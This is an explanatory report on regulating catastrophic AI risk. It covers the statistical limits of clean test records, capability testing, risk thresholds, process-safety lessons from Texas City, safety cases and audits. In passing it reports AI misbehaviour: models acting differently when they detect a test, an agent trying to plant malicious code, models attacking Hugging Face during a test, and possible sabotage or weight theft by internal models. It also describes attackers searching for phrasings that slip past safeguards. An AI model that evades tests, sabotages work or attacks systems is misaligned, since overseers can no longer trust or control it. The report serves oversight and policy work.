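Thousands of successful tests and no reported disasters are weak evidence about rare disasters. If an AI company's employee warned an official, the official would probably check the warning against the company's test results and incident record. If both were clean, the official might decide that the employee was worrying too much. A calculation that drug regulators use shows how weak this evidence is.

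### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it, and one result does not affect another. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the upper bound on p at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This result is called the **rule of three**.

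The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* and matters mainly for very small studies. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the approximation 3/n for more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no complications. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survived could still have a true death rate of 3 percent.

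| | Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Later use | Failures the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 3,000 patients | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million patients | 1,000 |
| AI model | 10,000 test runs | 3 in 10,000 | 1 billion runs | 300,000 |

The bound is an upper limit on failures, not a forecast. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the model might never fail or might fail tens of thousands of times, and the runs can't show which.

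To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need 3 billion clean runs. Even then, a model exactly at the bound would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a billion uses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of any failure in those billion uses was below 5 percent, the developer would need about 58 billion clean runs. If each run cost ten cents, the tests would cost $5.8 billion, and the developer would have to repeat them for its next model.

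A billion uses is also a small number for deployed models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day.

Tests of ordinary size are still useful for common harms. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of such requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight test suites and found current suites adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

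### What a lack of reported incidents shows

Incident counts cover far more uses than tests do, but they depend on people noticing and reporting failures. If people report only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). Suppose nobody reports a certain failure in 10 million agent sessions. The true rate is probably below 3 in 10 million if people would have reported every case, but it could be as high as 50 in 10 million if they report only 6 percent.

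According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance tells companies not to use voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is. If the side effect never appeared in a company's trials, the company should instead apply the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of participants to get an upper bound on the rate. This bound can greatly overstate the danger. For trials with 600 participants, it is 1 in 200, even if the side effect affects only 1 patient in 100,000.

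For catastrophes, the most natural unit to count is years. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so widely used chatbots had been around for about four years by the end of 2026. If none of those years contained a catastrophic failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 percent a year. It would be a mistake to treat this bound as an estimate, particularly since the models of 2022 were much less capable than those of 2026. But it does show that four years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence of safety.

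### Failures with a shared cause

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is reasonable for most drug-induced liver injuries. According to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guide for drug companies, the severe cases that clinical trials tend to miss result mostly from patients' individual susceptibilities. One patient's liver failure therefore does not make another's more likely.

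Test runs of an AI model can be much less independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs 100 slightly different versions of each. If all versions of a scenario give the same result, the 10,000 runs amount to only 100 trials, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed a safety system for a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming that test results are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software can be very likely to pass extensive tests despite having an unacceptably high failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a few early failures can sometimes increase confidence in a system, since they show that the test results are not perfectly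 correlated. If the system passes every test, the assessor needs other evidence to rule out a shared cause for those results.

Shared causes can also make failures happen together after release. Suppose 1,000 electricity companies each use a copy of the same AI agent, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure on a typical day, and the others can help it. If the failures come from a flaw that the same event triggers in every copy, all 1,000 companies have a failure on the same day, about one day in 1,000. Each copy's failure rate is the same in both cases, so testing one copy at a time could not show which case applies.

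### Tests that differ from use

Drug trials don't always match how patients use a drug. In July 1997 the FDA approved the painkiller bromfenac for no more than ten days at a time. Doctors prescribed it for longer to people with arthritis, and some of these patients suffered liver failure. All the severe cases involved more than ten days' use, and bromfenac was off the market by June 1998.

Unlike doctors who prescribe a drug, some users of an AI model will try to make it fail. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 10,000 random phrasings has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. An attacker can use software to search millions of phrasings, needs to succeed only once, and can publish the result. For anyone who copies that phrasing, the failure rate is then close to 100 percent, even though the rate across random phrasings, which the developer's test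 estimates, is still one in a million.

Ordinary differences in wording between testing and use also matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model may also behave differently in testing than in use if it detects the test.

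### Large and irreversible harms

The rule of three puts an upper limit on how often failures happen, but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. This is acceptable for liver injury, because each case harms one patient. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000 and a million people take it, about 100 will die or need a transplant. But a single model failure that helps someone start an epidemic can kill people who have never used the model. The death toll could be ten or a million, so a regulator could not predict it even from the exact number of failures.

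Drug regulation also depends on learning from harm to early patients. Bromfenac was on sale for about a year. In that time the FDA received reports of harm, strengthened the warnings, and received more reports before the drug was withdrawn. The process was slow and some patients were terribly harmed, but it protected later ones. If an AI system's first failure is a catastrophe, the same process begins too late. A regulator also cannot recall model weights that have been made public or stolen.

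### When nobody can assign a probability

Drug regulators can usually estimate the probability of a known harm. The FDA reports, for instance, that most drugs withdrawn for liver injury caused death or a transplant in at most one in 10,000 patients.

The chance that a group will use an AI model to release a dangerous virus next year is an example of **Knightian uncertainty**, meaning that nobody can put a reliable probability on it. It depends on who wants to try, how skilled they are, what the newest models can do and how well the police are working, and there is no long series of comparable years to consult.

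Regulators can always get a probability by asking an expert what odds they would accept on a bet, and they will sometimes need such numbers. But suppose one expert puts the chance of the virus attack at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million. Both estimates fit everything that has happened so far, and another 10,000 clean tests might change neither expert's mind. If they disagreed about a liver injury instead, a study of more patients would bring their estimates closer together.

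Carpenter and Ezell discuss harms that nobody has imagined, citing Nassim Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. But they also warn that being able to imagine an apocalypse does not justify the strictest possible rule, and they say regulators should consider how people would respond to the danger.

One way to act without probabilities is robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use to look for measures that work reasonably well in many possible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the method's suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested. Robust decision making would favour, for instance, making sure that a developer can shut down within minutes every copy of a model it is running. Unlike a filter for questions about particular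 viruses, that would help against dangers nobody has listed.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

A language model chooses its answers partly at random, so a harmful request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small models the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

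The researchers altered each model's internal activity to make rare harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as one hundredth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Jones and colleagues instead estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they tried more requests. They extrapolated this pattern from 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

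These methods improve on the rule of three, but they can't rule out a catastrophe. Jones and colleagues showed that their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. They also assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, and an inventive attacker's requests would not. Both methods depend on a person or another model to recognise a harmful answer, which is harder when the harm emerges from days of work by an agent.

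### Testing what a model can do

A regulator can test whether a model is capable of causing a particular disaster without waiting for outcomes. If skilled testers with plenty of time can't get useful help with a biological weapon from the model, its rate of misuse matters much less. Such testing is the best available substitute for outcome data, and it can work with far fewer trials because the testers are trying to produce the failure.

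The value of such a test depends on how well it separates dangerous models from safe ones. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur describes a team of testers that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed set of questions might instead draw a harmful answer from a dangerous model once in 1,000 questions and from a safer one once in 2,000. The developer would then need about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to lower the odds by the same factor.

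However, if the team also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. A high success rate alone therefore does not show that a team is good at this job. Developers could test the team by secretly training a dangerous ability into one of two otherwise similar models and seeing whether the team can tell which one has it.

One repeatable success on a capability test proves that a model has an ability, but many failures may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. These tests also become less useful as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model may have such an ability, a regulator has to judge how well the safeguards work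 and how many people will try to defeat them, which again requires estimating the chance of a rare failure.

### Warning signs that come before a disaster

Drug regulators make up for small trials by looking for milder injuries that predict severe ones. For liver damage, the FDA relies on a pattern called Hy's Law, in which a blood test shows both damaged liver cells and a build-up of bilirubin, a waste product that a working liver removes, and doctors can find no explanation other than the drug. About one in ten patients with this pattern dies or needs a liver transplant.

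If none of 3,000 closely watched patients shows the warning sign, the rule of three puts its rate below 1 in 1,000. The rate of cases that end in death or a transplant is then probably below 1 in 10,000. Without the warning sign, the company would need 30,000 patients to show this. In bromfenac's trials, two of the 1,195 patients had the warning sign. The FDA says this predicted severe injury in about one in 5,000 to 10,000 long-term users. After approval, the rate was about 1 in 10,000.

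For AI, the obvious warning signs are near misses, such as the July 2026 test in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Near misses can show which controls are failing and whether the problem is getting worse. But a regulator can't use them to estimate the probability of catastrophe without knowing how often a near miss leads to one. The FDA learned its one-in-ten ratio from patients who died or needed transplants. For catastrophic AI failures, the ratio could be one in 100 or one in a million.

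### Modelling a chain of events

Engineers in the nuclear industry estimate disasters they have rarely seen by breaking them into steps. A **fault tree** works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and an **event tree** works forwards from a first failure to its possible results. With invented numbers, a chain for a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people in a given year might look like this:

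- A capable group tries: 10 percent.
- A model gets the group past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped it: 5 percent.
- The group then produces and releases the virus: 2 percent.
- The outbreak kills at least 1,000 people: 10 percent.

Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give 1 in 100,000 a year.

This breakdown is useful even if the total is wrong, because it shows where a safeguard would help most and lets experts argue about one step at a time. But if each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, and all the errors are in the same direction, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 8 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who are too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about the rest. The chain also leaves out every route to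 disaster that its designers did not think of.

Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to model risks from frontier AI, including nine models of cyberattacks that estimate how much AI changes each step of an attack. They consider this field to be at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Cyberattacks are probably the easiest place to start because ordinary ones happen constantly, while there is no comparable record of people losing control of an AI system.

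### Limits on tolerable risk

A regulator that accepts the estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year still has to decide whether that is too high. A **risk threshold** is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects this and similar limits from other industries.

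Regulators often allow larger disasters only if they are much rarer. In this invented example, a disaster ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare:

| Deaths in one event | Highest acceptable frequency | Estimate for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years | Acceptable |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years | Acceptable |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 years | Ten times too high |

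If each disaster kills the smallest number of people listed in its row, the smallest and largest disasters each cause about 0.01 deaths a year on average. Only the largest exceeds the limit, because this regulator considers one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than 100 disasters with ten deaths each. The developer would have to make the largest disaster ten times less likely or keep the model off the market.

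Regulators disagree widely about these limits. For an event with 1,000 deaths, British safety officials set the acceptable level for transporting dangerous substances at 1 in a million a year and called anything above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. The Swiss environment office set its two limits for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a billion. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 would fall between the two British limits and be a million times the stricter Swiss one.

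The regulator also has to decide what the limit covers. If it allowed ten developers a risk of 1 in a million each, the public could face a total of 1 in 100,000. US rocket launch rules once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit on their combined risk.

Koessler and colleagues like risk thresholds in principle, because they address harm directly and force a company to decide what risk is acceptable before it sees the results. But they don't think AI risk estimates are good enough to determine whether a model should be released. There have been few incidents to learn from, and people don't understand well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know most about their models, and governments, which know most about potential attackers. A company that needs a low estimate also has many chances to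 produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set **capability thresholds**, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds, which often show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Developers also often left out a safety margin for errors in their tests, though the EU's Code of Practice calls for one. Some measured a model's added risk against their own previous model, and others against a competitor's. Such comparisons can miss a large change that builds up over a series of small steps, as can happen with medical devices cleared by comparison with existing devices.

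### What each instrument could catch

These limits affect the borrowed instruments differently.

| Instrument | Rare failures it could catch | Rare failures it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A dangerous ability that skilled testers can bring out | An ability nobody looks for, or a failure in one use in a million |
| Staged approval | Uncommon faults in ordinary work | Misuse by people outside the first group, or a flaw that one later event triggers everywhere |
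| Incident reporting | A cause that first produces near misses or smaller harms | A catastrophe with no smaller warning |
| Stop order | A danger that officials recognise while the developer still controls the model | A disaster that unfolds within hours, or one involving copied weights |
| General duty | A recognised danger, before anyone is hurt | A danger the industry has not recognised |
| Performance standard | A weakness that inspectors can measure, such as poor monitoring of agents | A failure they can't reproduce in a test |

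Staged approval can reveal rare faults even when the first group of users is small. If 5,000 people each give a model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, they complete 3 million tasks. If they found no failures, that would put the failure rate below 1 in a million, provided people noticed every failure and the tasks were independent. This limit is 300 times lower than 10,000 test runs without a failure would give, but it still allows up to 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

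A regulator deciding whether to approve a model for release should ask for evidence about its abilities and safeguards, and should not treat a long list of passed tests as proof that a catastrophe is unlikely. It could reasonably refuse a model if testers repeatedly obtained dangerous help from it. If they obtained none, approval would rest partly on a judgement about how good the testers were.

A general duty or a performance standard lets regulators act on a weakness without estimating how often it will lead to disaster. An inspector who finds that a developer can't shut down its own agents doesn't need to know whether the resulting risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Explosions at chemical plants are also too rare for any one plant to estimate the risk by counting them, so the rules for preventing major accidents focus on equipment and procedures.

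## Process safety rules for preventing major accidents

**Process safety** means preventing major accidents such as explosions and toxic releases, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. OSHA has had a separate rule for it, the process safety management standard, since 1992. The standard requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to work out how a disaster could happen, then maintain the equipment and procedures that prevent it.

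### Why OSHA wrote the standard

In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate that killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA investigated American companies that made or used the same chemical and found a gap in its own rules. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (OSHA, 1992) explains that existing standards dealt mainly with workers' routine exposure. For a large sudden release, inspectors often had only the general duty clause to enforce. In August 1985 a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people.

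OSHA then ran special inspections at a small group of chemical plants. It concluded that rules specifying particular equipment would not keep such plants safe and might discourage them from adopting new technology, so it proposed a standard based mainly on management practices. By then an explosion at a Phillips plant near Houston had killed more than 20 workers. In November 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to issue a standard and listed 14 things the standard had to contain.

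The White House budget office doubted that the rule would work and suggested that it expire after five years unless it significantly reduced accidents. OSHA forecast that within five years the rule would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80 percent. The rule is still in force.

### One change to a chemical plant

eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text of the standard, lists the amounts of each chemical that bring a site under the rule. They include 1,500 pounds of chlorine, 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate and, in most cases, 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place. Shops, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites where nobody normally works are exempt. Small companies are not, because the danger depends on how much of the chemical is present.

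Suppose a company wants to replace a pump with a faster one at a plant that uses chlorine. Because the new pump doesn't match the old one's specification, it counts as a change, and the company must first record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, the procedures that need revising and who has to authorise it. The company could install a matching pump without this record.

To judge the effect on safety, engineers can use the plant's process hazard analysis. A team that includes someone with experience of the process has already asked what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what would happen if the prevention failed. The company must update this analysis at least every five years. In this case, the team found that a relief valve would let the pressure out safely if a pipe became blocked. The engineers calculate that the valve is too small for the faster pump, so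 the company installs a larger one.

Before restarting, the company trains the operators and checks that the new equipment matches its design. It then adds the valve to its programme of inspections and tests, known in the standard as mechanical integrity. If the valve sticks during a test, the company must repair it before using it again, or keep the plant safe by other means until the repair is done.

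A year later, a pipe does become blocked. The valve opens late, and an operator stops the pump just in time. Nobody is hurt, but the company must begin an investigation within 48 hours because the event could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. The next hazard analysis must consider the event. The plant also needs an emergency plan in case the operator is too slow next time. At least every three years, the company must audit whether it is following these procedures and document how it corrected any faults.

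These elements depend on one another. Without the hazard analysis, the engineers might not have noticed that the valve was too small. If the company did not track changes to the plant, the hazard analysis would soon be out of date.

### The matching change to a model's safeguards

An AI developer might want to replace the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, because a new filter costs half as much to run. The model's weights would stay the same, so a law that covered only new models might not apply. A process safety rule would require the developer to treat the new filter as a change.

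The developer's hazard analysis would show how much it relied on the old filter. Reviewers would test both filters against the same attacks and might find that the new one missed requests in less common languages. Someone with authority to refuse the change would have to approve it, preferably someone whose budget would not benefit.

After the switch, testers would regularly send the filter dangerous requests to check that it still worked. The developer would investigate if a faulty update turned the filter off for an hour, even if nobody had made a dangerous request in that time. The emergency plan would name the people who could take the model offline at any hour.

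The comparison is weaker on the technical side. Engineers can calculate how much gas a valve will release, but there is no equivalent method for predicting which requests a filter will miss. OSHA can require "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" because engineering societies have published detailed codes for decades, but AI developers have much less published guidance to draw on.

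Developers may change their systems many times a day. If every change needed a full review, reviewers would soon approve changes without reading them. A better rule would let developers make routine changes quickly and require a full review for any change that affects a safeguard or gives a model new abilities or permissions.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about 8 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to see through. Liquid overflowed from the tower and shot out of a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15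 people and injured about 180, according to the Chemical Safety Board, or CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

All 15 were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the base of the vent stack. BP's own rules required a change review for each trailer. In September 2004 a team began the review for the first one and found that it would stand within 350 feet of the unit, so it needed an analysis of the danger. Nobody on the team knew how to do that analysis, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in that November, although the unit's superintendent never approved the change. BP then put nine more trailers in the same area without any review.

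The earlier hazard analysis also failed. It had concluded that nobody needed to plan for an overfilled tower, partly because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. But BP did not list these as critical instruments, and technicians did not maintain them properly. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by declaring a danger under control because of a safeguard, then forgetting that the conclusion depends on it.

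### What low injury rates failed to show

Before the explosion, the refinery's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious weaknesses at each. It said other companies had also used injury rates this way.

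Injury rates mostly reflect events such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. A company can reduce these with handrails and better driving rules, which do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing. The two hypothetical refineries below show how misleading injury rates can be.

| | Refinery A | Refinery B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of a major explosion each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
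| Average deaths a year from explosions that kill 15 people | 0.0015 | 0.15 |

A regulator that ranked them by injuries would inspect A first, although B is 100 times as likely to explode.

AI developers could make the same mistake, because they have far more data on everyday harms than on catastrophes. A developer could halve its models' wrong medical answers and faulty code each year without learning whether a thief could steal the models' weights. The risk of catastrophe might even rise as everyday harms fall, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes in ordinary work but may also give better help to an attacker.

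A regulator concerned with catastrophes needs to measure more than everyday harms. The CSB recommended that refineries track warning signs such as overdue inspections and near misses. For an AI developer, useful equivalents might be the number of known safeguard faults overdue for repair, the share of important changes that skipped review, and the time staff need in a drill to shut down every copy of a model. Someone would have to check these figures. At Texas City, maintenance staff could mark a job as closed even if the work was unfinished.

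### Whether the standard reduced accidents

There is little good evidence on whether the standard achieved the 80 percent reduction that OSHA forecast. The forecast was partly guesswork. The budget office had pointed to a safety programme at a power plant project that reduced accidents by 56 percent. OSHA replied that it was reasonable to expect about 25 percentage points more from a more comprehensive programme that had the force of law and applied to more dangerous sites. OSHA also had more favourable evidence, including figures from a chemical company that suggested a reduction of 97.5 percent.

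Major accidents are so rare that only a very large effect from a safety rule would be easy to see. If a country's major explosions fell from ten in the five years before a rule to two in the five years after, the rule would be a plausible explanation, but a fall to seven could easily be chance. OSHA wrote its standard after a run of terrible accidents, so the following years would probably have been safer even without it. In 2006 the accident data were still too limited to show which features of a plant's safety management prevented rare disasters.

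Texas City shows that a company could be subject to the standard for nearly 13 years and still break it on a large scale. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. But from 1995 until the explosion, federal OSHA had carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries. An OSHA official told the CSB that the agency's only fully trained and experienced team had three or four inspectors. OSHA had also focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so it was relying on the same misleading measure as BP.

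The explosion is therefore stronger evidence against leaving the standard unenforced than against the standard itself. But the standard also has gaps. BP told its refineries to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005, and it generally did not review how such cuts would affect safety. In 2007 the CSB asked OSHA to require change reviews for budget cuts, mergers and changes in staffing. The eCFR shows that in August 2026 the rule still covered changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but did not mention these organisational changes. An AI rule should cover them, because a developer that halves its safety team, or cuts testing from two months to two weeks, has made a major change even if its software stays the same.

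CSB's *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet* says American process safety rules have been little reformed since the 1990s, despite 26 recommendations from seven CSB investigations. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects the Texas City explosion with a later fatal fire at a refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five that the Baker panel had examined.

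### The British safety report

OSHA's standard lets a company keep its hazard analysis on file, so an official may never read it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a companion rule to protect the public, which requires companies to submit a risk management plan. But before the Texas City explosion, the EPA had not carried out a planned audit of the refinery under that rule.

In Britain, the operator of a high-hazard site must send the regulator a safety report that explains how it will prevent major accidents. Officials assess the report and can stop the site from operating if its precautions are seriously inadequate. They also inspect much more than American officials do. When the CSB compared Britain with the United States in 2007, Britain had nine refineries, and each received 80 to 150 days of planned inspection a year from a team of specialists.

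Federal OSHA could not match this at the thousands of sites its standard covers, but an AI regulator with only a few developers to inspect might.

Safety reports do not prevent every accident. In December 2005, nine months after Texas City, a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, which had to submit a safety report. The tank's gauge had stuck and the backup switch did not work. The explosion injured 43 people and killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday morning.

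### Safety cases for frontier AI

The British report is a close relative of the **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch what each might contain for a frontier model:

- **Scope:** anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's online service, and the developer monitors that use.
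- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million a year.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
- **Evidence:** experts have identified the abilities that would be dangerous, and tests have not found them in the model.

The objective in this sketch is far too strict for any number of clean test runs to establish through the rule of three, so the developer would have to rely on the argument about capability. If a model may have dangerous abilities, the developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

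Safety cases are most useful for exposing a developer's assumptions. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results are good enough, whereas a test report can leave that judgment to the reader. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. If the argument assumes that no customer can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a reviewer can try to remove them that way. If a customer succeeds after release, the developer can see which part of its argument failed. The sketch also includes conditions under which the developer would need a new safety case, such as giving the model further training that uses more than 10 percent of the original pretraining compute.

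There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them think they do. Critics say a bad one creates false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case left over 40 percent of the listed hazards unresolved. The people who prepared and checked the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

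In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. They identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them. Most of the AI versions that Feakins and colleagues examined concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

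They also criticise proposals that treat a company's organisation and staff training as relevant mainly to less capable models. They think safe working practices matter more as models become more capable, and the Texas City accident supports this view.

Feakins and colleagues seem right about what is missing, but it may be hard to add. This is because an aircraft engineer can usually predict how a thicker part will affect an engine, but an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. A fuller safety case could still record important decisions, such as removing material about dangerous viruses from the training data, and the evidence that they worked. It would rely more on final tests than an aircraft's safety case does.

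### When the hazard exists before any sale

OSHA's standard applies to a chemical company once it has enough of a dangerous chemical on site, whether or not it sells any. This is a good precedent for regulating the internal deployment of AI models. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. Developers also sometimes give unreleased models access to valuable internal systems. If a model sabotages its work on those systems or helps someone steal its weights while it is still unreleased, a requirement for approval before release comes too late to prevent the harm.

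A process safety rule for internal deployment would need to define which models it covers, much as OSHA uses a list of chemicals and quantities. It could apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or to any model that showed a dangerous ability in early tests. Before using the model for internal work, the developer would analyse the hazards and confirm that access limits and shutdown procedures worked. Later changes to the model's permissions would also need review, such as letting research agents start training runs without asking a person.

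Like the general duty clause, OSHA's standard protects only workers. The EPA's companion rule is a more useful model for AI because it makes companies describe their worst possible release. BP had told the agency that a release of hydrogen fluoride from Texas City could travel 25 miles, a radius that contained 550,000 residents. An AI developer could similarly describe the worst plausible result of losing control of an internal model or having its weights stolen. The developer would not need to estimate a probability, and the description would help officials decide how much protection to require.

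The law would also have to specify who decides whether internal use can begin. Under OSHA's standard, the company reviews a new process itself before starting it. The SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models before internal use. A British-style rule would fall between the two: the developer would submit a safety case, which the regulator could reject.

The British option seems most suitable, but a separate review of every model could be too slow, since developers may want to use a model within days of training it, or even before training ends. The regulator could instead review a safety case for the developer's general arrangements. The case would cover specified abilities and permissions, and the developer would need a new one before going beyond them.

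### Third-party audits

OSHA lets companies audit their own compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits, in which an independent body examines a firm's safety practices. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including its internal deployment, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

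They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. The second relies less on the company's own statements and should be a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now even a good audit might miss something a developer was determined to hide.

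An audit can also become outdated within days because models and safeguards change often. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. They would combine regular in-depth audits with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in an American state. Six developers also voluntarily promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of 2026.

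The best evidence that auditors are lenient towards companies that choose and pay them comes from an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Under the usual system, in which factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded a limit on particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

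AI auditors could face even stronger pressure, because losing a single frontier developer as a client might deprive an auditor of much of its income. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They also want an oversight body like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator could go further by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of their work.

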